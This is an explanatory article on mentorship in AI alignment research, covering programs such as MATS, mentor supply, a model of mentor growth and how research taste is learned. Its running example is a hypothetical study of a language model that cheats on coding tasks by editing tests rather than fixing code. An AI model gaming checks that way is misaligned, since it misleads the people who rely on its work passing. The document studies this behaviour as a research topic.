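# Mentorship and research supervision in AI alignment

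## What is research supervision in AI alignment, and who provides it?

Research supervision in AI alignment is the guidance that experienced researchers give to newer ones on their own research. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to check whether they do. It includes experiments, such as testing whether a language model will deceive its user or trying to read a model's internal workings (interpretability), as well as mathematical and philosophical work on what it means for a system to have goals. The person giving guidance is a mentor, even if the arrangement is informal, and the person receiving it is a mentee. Doctoral students are supervised by professors, fellows in short training programs by the researchers who lead their projects, and new employees of AI companies by colleagues. Some people get guidance by email from researchers who are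 willing to reply.

Alignment has much less in the way of settled problems and standards of proof than organic chemistry, where a student can learn the first from a textbook and the second from journal reviewers. A question like "Can we tell when a model is lying?" becomes a research problem only after someone decides what counts as lying, which models and tasks to study, and what result would change anybody's mind. A newcomer can easily make those choices badly or without noticing.

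Researchers also haven't agreed on what good work looks like. MATS, a large training program based in Berkeley and London, conceded in an account of its methods that defining "good alignment research" is very complicated and would need a separate post. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a written code, with rules such as mandatory public sharing of research artifacts. It draws on a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which describes a close-knit community that relies heavily on trust and reputation. Because the paper argues for its own code, it may overstate the lack of existing norms, but its claim is consistent with MATS's account. If reputation matters this much, newcomers have to learn the standard from particular people and then need one of those people to vouch for them.

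An experiment can finish in a week while its value stays unclear for months. For example, a method that catches deception in a small model may fail on a larger one, or the apparent deception may turn out to come from the wording of the prompts. Someone who has seen results fail in these ways can sometimes say early which new ones look fragile, a kind of judgment researchers call research taste.

### Five jobs under one name

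"Supervision" sounds like a single activity. It is really a bundle, and different people can do the different parts:

- Choosing and scoping a problem, which means turning an interest into a question that this person can answer with the time, skill and computing power available.
- Technical feedback on experiments, proofs, code and drafts.
- Accountability: a regular meeting or deadline at which the mentee has to show something, and a person who notices when nothing has moved for three weeks.
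- Introductions and references.
- Personal support, for the weeks when the project is failing or the mentee suspects that she is.

A mentor's reference is an important part of what a program offers. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in a podcast interview (The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*) that applicants for jobs in the field need a concrete piece of research with their name on it and references from people employers trust, and that it is very hard to get ahead without these.

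In a testimonial on the MATS website, Dan Valentine, a former MATS fellow who now works at Anthropic, credits his mentor with long discussions of the research, advice on direction, access to more models and a large computing budget, and introductions to people who in some cases became collaborators. Programs choose favorable testimonials to advertise themselves, but this one is still useful because it is specific and adds something missing from the list above. A well-placed mentor can get a mentee access to models and computing power that she could not get alone.

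Research on workplace mentoring has a standard way to sort these jobs. In 1985 Kathy Kram, a researcher at Boston University, divided what mentors do into career functions and psychosocial functions. ELGPN's *Mentoring*, a glossary entry from a European career guidance network, lists the career functions as sponsorship (putting someone forward for opportunities), coaching, protection, exposure to influential people, and challenging work. It lists the psychosocial functions as role modelling, counselling, acceptance and confirmation, and friendship. Scoping and feedback fall under coaching and challenging work, introductions and references under sponsorship and exposure, and personal support under the psychosocial functions. Accountability fits awkwardly, probably because Kram was writing about people in organizations, who usually have a boss to set deadlines, while a researcher on a grant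 may not.

The workplace literature also defines "mentor" more narrowly than alignment researchers do. Ragins, in *Mentor Functions and Outcomes*, describes mentors as people with advanced experience and knowledge who are committed to furthering a protégé's career. Higgins and Kram, in *Reconceptualizing Mentoring at Work*, add that a mentor generally gives a great deal of both career and psychosocial help. Alignment researchers use the word for any experienced person who guides a junior person's research, sometimes for only an hour a week over three months, with nearly all of that time spent on experiments. Such a person may give excellent technical feedback but do almost nothing else on the list.

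A mentee whose supervisor does only some of these jobs can still get enough support if other people do the rest. Kram and Isabella (1985), in *Mentoring Alternatives*, interviewed 25 pairs of people about their working relationships and found that peers could provide both career and psychosocial support at every career stage. Whether an arrangement works depends on whether someone is responsible for each job, and in alignment, who is responsible for what varies a lot between arrangements.

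### One newcomer, five arrangements

Suppose a newcomer called Ines has just finished a computer science degree. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and she wants to know whether that reasoning gives any warning when a model is about to cheat on a programming task.

She could do a doctorate. Her advisor, the university academic formally responsible for a doctoral student, would help her narrow the question over several years, criticize her drafts, and eventually write her recommendation letters for jobs. Other students in the group would help with much of the daily debugging. One person would handle almost every career function, which works well if the advisor is good and has time. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2020), an academic center based at the University of California, Berkeley, reported 9 faculty investigators and roughly 25 PhD students,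 about three per investigator, as well as 18 affiliate faculty.

Or she could join a cohort program, a fixed-term fellowship, often about three months long, that admits a group of mentees and matches them with mentors. At MATS she would apply to streams, which are groups of mentees who work on a shared research agenda under one mentor or a few co-mentors. MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. If admitted, she could expect at least one hour a week with her mentor, plus messages in between. Her mentor would help her scope the cheating project and criticize the results.

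Much of the rest would fall to a research manager, a program employee who supports a mentee's planning, progress and wellbeing while the mentor provides subject expertise. MATS's research managers meet most fellows weekly and also talk to the mentors. It helps to keep the two roles separate because Ines will want a reference from her mentor, which gives her a motive to hide that she has been stuck for a fortnight. When MATS created the role, one of its stated aims was to resolve problems that fellows would not take to their mentors. The other fellows would keep Ines company, and she would have deadlines for a research plan midway and a symposium at the end. If all went well, she could apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funded work.

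A third possibility is a job on the safety team of a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The team would have largely decided what Ines works on before she arrived. Her manager would keep her accountable, and the colleagues who share her code would give technical feedback because they need the code to work. Labs also run fellowships that resemble cohort programs. Anthropic offers its fellows close mentorship from its researchers and about $15,000 a month for computing, and says that over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time. A mentor in such a fellowship may also be a future colleague with a say in whether the lab hires Ines.

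If her interest turned to rules for AI companies, she might take a policy fellowship. Kidd names GovAI, IAPS, RAND and the Horizon fellowship as programs that focus more on governance than his own does. Her research question would change, perhaps to whether a regulator should require companies to keep a model's reasoning readable, and she would get feedback on memos rather than experiments. Introductions would matter at least as much as before, because a memo has to reach an official who can use it.

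Or she could work as an independent researcher, without an employer, university or formal supervisor, often living on a grant. She would then have to arrange every part of her supervision herself. She might send a draft to four senior researchers and hear from one, agree with a friend to compare progress every Friday, and treat the grant report as her deadline. She can get good guidance this way, but it's easier for people who already know whom to write to.

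Researchers often go through several of these during their careers. According to his biography on the MATS site, Johannes Treutlein was a MATS fellow in the summer of 2022, then began a doctorate at CHAI, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. He describes MATS as a matchmaker that got him into his mentor's projects, and says this would have been harder without it.

### From workshops to programs

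In the mid-2010s Ines would have had far fewer choices. One of the main ones was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked mostly on mathematical problems. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) reports that the institute set up six workshops that summer to introduce researchers to open problems. It also started a summer fellows program for computer scientists and mathematicians with the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. MIRI's *2016 Summer Program Recap* (2016) describes the next year's program as an immersive crash course on the institute's active projects. It lasted 16 days and had 14 attendees, from undergraduates to startup founders to assistant professors. The program served as recruitment as well as training from the beginning, and the recap notes that the 2015 edition led MIRI to hire one full-time and two part-time researchers.

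CHAI opened in 2016 and introduced the doctoral route. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists a July 2018 weekend for interns from both institutions. The participants included Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner, who were each on a mentor list within about four years, and Linda Linsefors, who had already tried to solve the supervision problem in a different way.

Linsefors's idea was the AI Safety Camp, first held on Gran Canaria in April 2018. The format tried to use as little expert time as possible, and she and her fellow organizers said they chose it partly because few experts were available to train newcomers. Thirty-two people applied, the organizers accepted 25, and 21 could come. They formed five teams around projects that participants had proposed, prepared online for about six weeks, and then spent ten days together. The camp cost €11,572, or roughly €550 per participant.

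The camp had no teachers. Team members gave each other technical feedback, and two people with experience of mentoring at rationality workshops were available to help with personal problems. Outside experts advised remotely, and this part worked least well. Many senior researchers answered slowly, so the organizers risked reaching the wrong specialists if they wrote before the teams had topics, and getting no answer in time if they waited. Some teams did get comments on their proposals from senior researchers, including Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans. One team later received funding from Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to continue its work.

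MATS began in late 2021 with nearly the opposite design, with one expert, Hubinger, as the only mentor. SERI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, recruited promising participants from an introductory course and paid them for a six-week trial at ten hours a week. Each participant worked through a reading list Hubinger had chosen, then rewrote and extended an existing piece of research, usually a forum post. Hubinger judged the results and decided who went on to two months of original research on problems from his list. Kidd, who took part, remembers about five people reaching that stage, and credits Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang with founding the program.

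The program grew. SERI (2022) named 17 mentors for the cohort that opened for applications the next autumn, including Turner and all three researchers who had commented on the camp's proposals. That cohort was also the first to have support staff. By the summer of 2025, MATS had 98 fellows and 57 mentors. It had received applications from 115 prospective mentors, which is surprising given the common claim that mentors are scarce. Kidd said the plan for the summer of 2026 was 120 fellows. MATS (2026) then announced its first autumn cohort, from 28 September to 4 December 2026, with new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organizations, as part of a move to three cohorts a year. There are now many other programs; Kidd's list includes ERA, SPAR, Pivotal and Astra.

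It is hard to say how many people this supervision serves. *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI*, a 2023 estimate based on a profile by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, put the number at around 400 worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them worked in technical safety research, a category that is close to alignment research but not identical to it. The central estimate is surely too low by now. MATS says that it has trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021 and that 80% of its alumni work in the field, which would make over 400 people from one program alone. A firmer number would require deciding who counts, including whether to count a university researcher who spends half the week on alignment but doesn't use the term.

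## Is there a shortage of mentors, and how do mentees become mentors?

People who say that alignment is short of mentors can mean at least three things: too few people can mentor well, those who can have too few free hours, or good mentors have time but nobody is paying for mentees to work under them. The remedy depends on which is true. Training courses won't make up for a lack of funding, and more funding won't help if every good mentor's week is already full.

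Some people say there is a shortage of mentors, including Ryan Kidd of MATS, who wrote in a forum comment that producing a researcher often takes an apprenticeship with "a scarce group of mentors". Yet his program turns away a large share of the people who offer to mentor for it.

### Scarce supervisors and surplus mentors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies for MATS. His report concluded that a lack of senior people who can supervise is a major limit on how fast technical organizations grow. Even when an organization has money, he wrote, each senior researcher can take on only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. Organizations therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision, and those people are usually senior already. Juniors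 who would need a year of guidance to become that independent have trouble finding a mentor.

Teichman also found that some larger organizations were an exception. They clearly had the capacity to supervise more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

MATS calls the report a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study. The report doesn't include the number of interviewees who named supervision as their main limit, or an estimate of how many juniors one senior can supervise. MATS also has an interest in the answer, since it exists to provide mentoring and asks for donations in the same post. I don't think that makes the finding wrong, because hiring managers have little reason to invent a shortage of supervisors, but the report is evidence of what employers believe about the shortage, not a measurement of it.

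The figures for MATS's Winter 2024-25 cohort seem to contradict the claim that mentors are in short supply. MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors. The average number of fellows each expected to take added up to about 223, nearly three times the 80 fellows MATS expected to accept. The next summer looked similar, when only about half of the people who applied to mentor ended up doing so.

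The 223 is probably too high as an estimate of real capacity. It is easy to write "three" on a form, and some people would have lowered the number after checking their schedules. Programs also share mentors, so adding up their mentor lists would count some people more than once. According to MATS, for example, the biosecurity researcher Gary Abel has mentored for SPAR, MATS, ERA and a scheme run by the funder Coefficient Giving. Still, even if half of the offers were not real, more than 110 would remain for 80 places.

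### Why both can be true

One explanation is that many of the 87 weren't good enough. MATS asked outside advisors to rate them, accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10, and took some of those between 5 and 7. But MATS says it chose these cut-offs partly to fit the number of fellows it wanted. An applicant rated 6 might have been rejected for a cohort of 80 but accepted for one of 150. We therefore can't tell from the cut-offs how many applicants were able to mentor well. A count of those who scored below 5 would give a better idea.

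Lack of money may also limit the number of places. For its Winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing, along with housing, food and travel. At those rates, the 143 extra places that mentors asked for in 2024-25 would cost about $6.2 million before housing, travel and staff, which is a lot for a nonprofit that depends on donors. But on its *Founding and Field-Building* page, which advertises a 2026 track for people starting organizations, MATS claims that available funding is growing faster than the field's capacity to use it, and that management is increasingly the bottleneck. MATS has a reason to stress this when recruiting founders. If the claim is right, lack of money may explain the limit on places in 2024-25 better than in 2026.

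I think the most convincing explanation is that mentoring a fellow for a summer is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee. A mentor who promises an hour a week for 12 weeks commits to 12 hours of meetings per fellow, plus messages. A manager who gives a new employee the same weekly hour will spend almost 50 hours on it in a year, with no end date. She also has to find the employee's next project and deal with the consequences if the hire was a mistake. The same researcher could therefore sincerely offer to take three fellows and also tell an interviewer that she has no room for another employee.

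If this is right, short programs do less to relieve the shortage employers complain about than the programs' size suggests. Some of Teichman's interviewees said that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. An employer who can't tell the two apart has to assume that a new hire may need a lot of a senior person's time.

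### Mentors, fellows and applicants in 2026

The number of MATS mentors is growing much faster than the number of fellows, according to MATS's own figures. These come from its *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026* pages, and the 2026 figures were plans.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

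A good part of this change may come from co-mentoring, so it doesn't necessarily mean the shortage is over. The summer 2026 cohort included a "megastream", in which researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations shared a pool of applicants. Each project there had a primary mentor, who made the main decisions, and some had co-mentors who came to meetings as needed. A fellow with one primary mentor and two co-mentors adds three people to the mentor count, but might still get only about an hour of mentors' attention a week. When MATS described its Winter 2024-25 cohort, it counted co-mentors as a single mentor, and by that count the typical fellow shared a mentor with two others.

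Mentors also vary widely in how many people they take on. For the summer of 2026, MATS (2025) announced that Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, would start with about 32 people in a five-week online trial and then supervise about eight of them in person for 12 weeks. He had already worked with about 60 MATS fellows. Losing one mentor like him would hurt the program more than losing several co-mentors.

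Far more people now apply to be mentored. The most detailed numbers come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data. It counts 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 after removing duplicates. Of these, 804 went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, and waitlisted the other 63.

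Mentors in at least one stream thought each of those 63 people was worth ranking. This could reflect a shortage of places or, equally, a shortage of mentors' time, since a mentor with time for only one fellow will sensibly rank two in case their first choice declines.

A companion page, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, lists 2,210 completed applications for the same cohort, up from 1,184 four cohorts earlier. The page's commentary is unreliable, because it describes a rise in the share of applicants whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree, while the table above it shows a fall from 44% to 35%. The raw counts are more believable, because they roughly agree with each other and with the number of fellows MATS announced.

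### Can a course make better mentors?

None of these numbers measure how good the mentors are. If people can learn to mentor well in a day, a shortage of good mentors would be easy to fix. Researchers have used randomized trials to test this, though in American medical research rather than in alignment.

Pfund et al. (2014), in *Training Mentors of Clinical and Translational Research Scholars*, recruited 283 pairs of mentors and mentees at 16 academic health centers. They randomly assigned 144 of the mentors to an eight-hour course and left the other 139 without one. The mentors on the course discussed case studies about six skills:

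- communicating well;
- agreeing on expectations;
- checking what a mentee understands;
- working with people from different backgrounds;
- building a mentee's independence;
- helping with her career.

The mentors rated themselves on 26 items, using a scale from 1 to 7, before the course and again three months after it. The trained group's average rose by 0.40 points and the untrained group's by 0.18, so the course added about 0.22 points to the trained mentors' self-ratings.

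Mentors who have just given up eight hours for a course have a motive to believe that it worked. Their mentees' ratings are better evidence, because 93% of the mentees didn't know which group their mentor was in. The change in these ratings from before the course to after it did not differ significantly between the trained and untrained groups (P = .20). The interviewers also asked the mentees to look back and rate again how skilled their mentor had been at the start. Measured from this remembered starting point, trained mentors improved by 0.35 points and untrained mentors by 0.16, a significant difference. The abstract reports this comparison but not the first one.

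I would still give the second comparison some weight. Memory is unreliable, but it should be about equally unreliable in both groups if the mentees didn't know who had taken the course. Also, 44% of the trained mentors' mentees described at least two improvements in their mentor's behavior, compared with 24% in the other group. The course probably helped a little.

The other trial found larger effects but used weaker measurements. *A randomized controlled pilot study of the University of Minnesota mentoring excellence training academy* (Weber-Main, Shanedling et al., 2019) reports on 59 mentors at one university. One group took an online module of about 90 minutes and then five hours of workshops, while the other received a two-page tip sheet. After three months, the trained mentors' ratings of their own skills had risen by 0.85 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.17 for the tip-sheet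 group, and 72% said they had changed how they mentored, compared with 29%.

In all of these results, the mentors rated themselves. They knew which group they were in, the researchers had chosen the questions to match the course, and nobody asked their mentees. Weber-Main and colleagues acknowledge most of this, but they also write that mentees in the earlier trial had confirmed the mentors' gains, which leaves out the comparison that found no difference.

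Later work hasn't filled the gap. Hyun, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Revalidation of the Mentoring Competency Assessment to evaluate skills of research mentors*, rechecked the rating scale from the first trial on 1,626 mentors, because its designers had tested it on a small group of mostly senior white men. Even a sounder scale records only mentors' opinions of their own skills when they rate themselves. Cameron, Carnethon and colleagues (2025), in *Development and assessment of a Mentor Training Workshop Series and Certificate Program*, report that 46 faculty members who completed a certificate at Northwestern University rated themselves higher on all nine skills in the survey. The study had no comparison group, and the 46 were presumably among the keenest of the 345 people who had attended at least one workshop.

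Alignment mentors also need to know which problems are worth working on, which isn't one of the first trial's six skills. A day's training might teach a strong researcher to agree on expectations with her mentee in the first week, but it can't supply the research judgment that made the mentee want to work with her.

### From mentee to mentor

New mentors have to come from somewhere, and people who were recently mentees are the obvious source. They have several ways in.

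The gentlest way to start mentoring is to share the work with someone more senior. In one biosecurity stream in MATS's Autumn 2026 cohort, the lead mentor meets the fellow once a week, and a postdoc or doctoral student from his group also gives feedback about once a week. A doctoral student in that role can practice supervising while she still has her own supervisor to ask for help.

Another way to become a mentor is to lead a project. In the same cohort's Anthropic stream, researchers pitch projects at the start of the program, and the person who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor. A researcher can therefore start mentoring with one good project and a few hours a week, long before she has her own research agenda.

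Research management is a less direct route to mentoring. Research managers get a lot of practice noticing when a project is stuck and handling awkward conversations, but less practice judging technical work. Teichman's interviewees say demand for research managers is growing. Kidd, who has a doctorate in physics, moved further into management, going from MATS participant to running the organization. He has influenced the supervision of several hundred people, mostly without being their mentor.

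Finally, some mentees start an organization and then have staff to guide. MATS describes Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, as both an alumnus and a mentor, and quotes him saying that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't have happened without the program. Jesse Hoogland is the executive director of Timaeus, which MATS also lists among the organizations its alumni co-founded. In a testimonial for MATS, he calls the program the inflection point that set him up to become a technical safety researcher. He went from mentee to leading a research organization within a few years, though the testimonial is about becoming a researcher, not supervising others. Founders also create more places for juniors, since each new organization can hire them. But a promising researcher who starts one then spends much of her week on fundraising and payroll.

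MATS doesn't appear to publish the share of its alumni who now mentor, though it says that around 10% have co-founded a safety organization or research team. The unsigned summary of a 2025 MATS alumni survey, which had 123 respondents, covers employers, publications and funding but has no figure for mentoring. MATS could probably work out the share quickly by comparing its list of past fellows with its list of mentors.

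### How fast could the supply grow?

That missing share matters a great deal, as a simple model shows. Suppose that a field has 100 mentors, that each of them takes two new mentees a year, and that 5% of mentors stop each year. These numbers are only for illustration. The yearly growth in mentors is then

growth = (mentees per mentor × share of mentees who become mentors) − share of mentors who stop.

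If 5% of the 200 mentees become mentors, the field gains 10 mentors and loses 5 each year, so the number of mentors grows from 100 to 105 in the first year, or by 5%. If 20% do, the field gains 40 and the number grows by 35%. At 2.5%, new mentors only replace those who leave, and below that the number of mentors slowly falls.

This assumes that mentees become mentors as soon as their year is over, which few could do well. Suppose instead that everyone takes four extra years, about as long as Hubinger and Turner needed after their 2018 workshop. The number of mentors next year is now 95% of this year's number, plus the new mentors who trained four years earlier:

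M(t+1) = 0.95 × M(t) + 2 × c × M(t−4)

Here M(t) is the number of mentors in year t, and c is the share of mentees who become mentors. If the field starts with 100 mentors and no earlier mentees on their way to becoming mentors, the two versions diverge quickly.

| Share who become mentors | Delay | Mentors after 5 years | Mentors after 10 years | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 128 | 163 | 5% |
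| 5% | 4 years | 87 | 107 | 3.7% |
| 20% | none | 448 | 2,011 | 35% |
| 20% | 4 years | 117 | 262 | 17% |

With the delay, the number of mentors falls for four years, from 100 to 81, because existing mentors leave before any new ones are ready. Even in the optimistic case, the field has 262 mentors after ten years, about an eighth of what it would have had without the delay. The delay doesn't change the break-even share, so it can't turn a growing field into a shrinking one in the long run. But it slows growth by years, and many alignment researchers think they have little time.

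Cutting the delay from four years to two would raise long-run growth in the optimistic case from 17% to about 22%, which is a reason to let people co-mentor early. But the model assumes that all mentors are equally good, and someone who starts supervising after one project may have little to pass on. It also assumes that there will always be enough money and applicants. The 2,011 mentors in the third row would need about 4,000 mentees a year, nearly twice the number who applied to MATS for summer 2026.

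MATS has grown much faster than anything in the table, from 7 mentors in the summer of 2022 to a planned 100 in the summer of 2026. If mentees needed four years to become mentors, former MATS fellows couldn't have filled those places, because only about 36 people had reached the main research stage by the end of that first summer. Either some of them became mentors much sooner, or MATS found most of its new mentors among researchers who had trained elsewhere, in doctoral programs and company teams. I suspect the second explains more of the growth. The model leaves those researchers out, and nobody has published an estimate of how many more of them would be willing to mentor. Mentor applications are open for both the winter and summer 2027 MATS cohorts.

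## What do mentors pass on, and how is research judgment learned?

Someone who has finished only one research project can still teach a beginner how to set up an experiment, how to write an update that a busy person will read, and what to do after three days without progress. An interviewer working for MATS asked seven mentors what they had valued and found lacking in their 2022 mentees, and was surprised by how often they brought up motivation, mental health and social skills. The mentors described people who wasted a lot of time working everything out alone, and people who got discouraged when their first one or two research directions failed. The interviewer thought training could help with most of these problems.

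Research taste takes much longer to learn, and it is probably the main thing a beginner can't get from someone a year ahead of her.

### What research taste consists of

The phrase "research taste" seems fairly recent. *Two rules for good research taste*, drawing on a quick search, cites a 2009 note by Dah Ming Chiu as the earliest use. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) defines taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. In 2025 Neel Nanda defined it more broadly to include every decision in a project that has no obvious way to find the right answer, such as which odd result to pursue, which experiment will settle a question, and which claim in a mess of findings deserves a paper.

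Nanda prefers the broad definition because he thinks good judgment is a fairly general skill, so getting better at one kind of decision helps with the others. This is his impression, and he has not tested it. If he is right, a mentee who chooses a research problem perhaps twice a year can get better at choosing by practicing on the small decisions she makes every day.

He divides taste into four ingredients. Intuition is the quick sense that an idea is promising, or that a result looks too neat. A conceptual framework is knowledge a researcher can reason from explicitly, such as how information moves through a language model and what each standard technique can and can't show about it. The strategic picture is a view of which questions matter and what people have already tried. Conviction is the confidence to keep going through weeks of bad results.

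Suppose Ines, who is studying whether a model's reasoning gives any warning of cheating, finds that her model writes "let me just make the tests pass" before half of its cheats. Her intuition might make her suspicious of such a convenient phrase. With her framework, she could explain the suspicion, because programmers write this all the time and the model may also write it before honest solutions. From the strategic picture, she would know that others have already shown that models sometimes announce their cheating, and that the cases without an announcement are more interesting. She will also need some conviction if the phrase turns out to mean nothing and she has to start again.

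Conviction can also be harmful. Nanda warns that people generally become confident in their ideas well before those ideas are good. He often mentors people who are too attached to a flawed idea and don't engage well with criticism, and he has found that seeing a few exciting ideas fail helps them.

### Why taste is slow to learn

A researcher often notices a misread plot within minutes, but she may not learn for months that she chose a bad problem. Even then, she can't be sure whether the idea was poor, the code was faulty, or she gave up a week too early.

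Olah thinks the fundamental difficulty in developing research taste is that people get only a few pieces of feedback on it each year. Nanda compares the learner to a neural network with too little training data. Doing research alone is like reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and eventually gets a reward. A mentor's opinions are more like supervised learning, in which each example comes with an answer.

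If a project takes four months, Ines finds out only three times a year how well she chose a problem. If she brings her mentor ten ideas a week for 12 weeks and he scores each from 1 to 10, she gets 120 scores. Olah recommends an exercise much like this one, in which the mentee thinks over the scores and then discusses those she still disagrees with. A mentor's score is a guess about how a project would have gone, and Olah says such feedback is generally of lower quality than trying the idea.

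Nanda advises people new to interpretability not to try to develop research taste at first. He suggests they spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, to practice skills they can get quick feedback on. When they need a serious problem, they can get one from a mentor or slightly extend an existing paper.

### How to learn from a mentor's answers

Nanda also describes several ways of getting more out of each conversation with a mentor and each finished project:

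1. Before asking the mentor a question, predict the answer and the reasons for it.
2. When the answer is a surprise, find out what the mentor knew or noticed.
3. Repeat the mentor's reasoning in different words and ask what is missing. Nanda calls this one of his most effective tactics for learning from people.
4. Write down what an experiment or project is likely to show before starting it.
5. Afterwards, review what worked and what didn't, and ask whether the cause was judgment, execution or luck. He recommends at least an hour for this, even after a project that took only a few days.

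The prediction in the first step matters because almost any sensible advice seems obvious once given. If a mentee has written down the opposite, she can't tell herself that she knew it all along.

Suppose Ines has found 20 tasks on which her model cheats by changing the tests instead of fixing the code. She has time for one of two experiments before her next deadline. In the first, she would run the model on 500 tasks and have another model label whether the reasoning on each task mentions cheating. This would tell her how often the model mentions cheating in its reasoning when it cheats. In the second, she would cut off the reasoning at ten points in each of the 20 known cheats, have the model continue 50 times from each point, and plot how often it goes on to cheat. That makes 10,000 continuations, but they all come from the same 20 tasks.

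She predicts that her mentor will prefer the 500 tasks, because a larger sample supports a stronger claim, but he prefers the 20. His reason is similar to one in *MATS Models* (2022) by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has mentored at MATS. Wentworth points out that a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information. He would rather run a quick experiment that gives him a useful view of the system, so that he can answer his question and may also notice things he hadn't thought to ask about.

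The labelling experiment depends on Ines already knowing what a warning looks like. If 60% of cheats came with one, neither she nor her mentor could tell whether the other 40% had no warning or had one that the labelling model missed. The plot would show the point in the reasoning where cheating becomes likely, and she could then read that passage.

Ines repeats this back as "small samples are better early on". Her mentor says this isn't what he meant. Twenty tasks would be too few for a paper, and he wants her to run the 500 as well, once she can see from the plot what to label. If she hadn't paraphrased him, she would have learned a rule about sample sizes and probably misapplied it on her next project.

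Before starting, she writes that there is a 70% chance that cheating becomes likely suddenly, at one particular sentence. Her mentor says 80%. In 14 of the 20 tasks, the likelihood rises gradually instead. Both were wrong about the result, but the experiment was still a good choice because she now knows not to search for a single telltale sentence. In her review, she should assess her prediction separately from her choice of experiment, and record that her mentor was more confident than she was but also wrong.

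### What a mentor can't explain

Ines's mentor could put his reason into words, but Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. This is called tacit knowledge, and people pick it up mostly by watching and practicing.

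In a study published in 1974, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British groups that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser developed in Canada. The design was public, but no group got a laser working from written information alone. The successful groups had all been in contact with people who had already built one, though even this didn't guarantee success. The builders hadn't recognized that some details were important. For instance, the length of an electrical lead turned out to be critical, and people whose lasers worked had sometimes kept it short without knowing they needed to.

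Collins could tell who had learned to build a laser by whether their laser worked, but there is no equally simple way to check whether someone has acquired research taste.

Wentworth, in *The Apprentice Experiment*, distinguishes skills a mentor can explain from those he can only demonstrate, a distinction Collins would probably recognize. A mentee could learn the first kind from textbooks and her own mistakes, but a mentor speeds this up by pointing out a mistake and explaining the general pattern behind it. He has to judge when to step in, because she comes to rely on him if he does so too early and wastes weeks stuck if he does so too late. Other skills are so ingrained that the mentor doesn't notice them or can't explain them. He has to demonstrate these, let her try, and hope that she picks up what he does differently, ideally through daily contact.

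Some mentors deliberately show mentees how they do research. In the online training before MATS's Winter 2023-24 program, Nanda held live sessions in which participants watched him do research. Mentees can also pick up a standard that nobody set out to teach. In *Practicing AI research*, Jason Wei recalls that working closely with an extremely successful researcher forced him to develop his taste, because such people aren't interested in incremental ideas.

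### What came of the apprentice experiment

Wentworth tried to pass on his skills to Aysajan, a business-school academic with a doctorate in operations research who had posted on the forum LessWrong asking to be somebody's apprentice. The plan was to spend a few months mostly on problems outside alignment, which Wentworth considered too difficult to practice in. Their work included writing exercises and trying to come up with 10 to 20 hard problems for Aysajan to focus on. Wentworth deliberately chose no measure of success, writing that it would be "quite obvious" if the apprenticeship went as well as he hoped.

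It doesn't seem to have gone that well. Wentworth said in a later comment that he didn't think the practice on hard problems ever really got started. He had given Aysajan a lot of freedom to choose problems, and now thought he should have assigned them early on and taught problem choice later. He had also started with technical material before noticing that Aysajan lacked the more basic habit of keeping a concrete example in mind while thinking about something abstract. Wentworth described what he learned about teaching, but not how much Aysajan improved.

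This case involves one apprentice and no measure of success, so it can't show whether apprenticeship works. The lesson about the order of teaching is more useful, because Nanda gives nearly the same advice even though his research is very different from Wentworth's.

The experiment also led to exercises that make Wentworth's distinction less clear. He had tested about half of the exercises in *MATS Models* with Aysajan. In one, a person reads the abstract of an unfamiliar paper and tries to sketch a concrete example after every sentence, while a partner complains that the example is still too vague. Wentworth had been slow to notice that this habit was missing, but two beginners can now practice it without him. Some tacit knowledge may therefore be knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been.

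Other skills were harder to turn into exercises. Wentworth admits that his workshop on designing fast experiments relied heavily on his own feedback to each group. He also says he doesn't know whether the workshops have any lasting effect on participants' skills, although participants reported getting a lot out of them. One participant, in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, called the training a very good experience, but guessed that Wentworth emphasized some of the skills more than other alignment researchers would.

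### When is a mentor's intuition reliable?

That participant's guess raises the possibility that a mentee could learn to think like her mentor without learning to think well, since mentors may be confident about things they have never had a chance to learn.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite directions. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, and Klein for studying experienced people whose quick judgments are often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they largely agreed that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Global Crisis Blog (2009) summarizes the second condition as prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the second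 condition depends on the first, since experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

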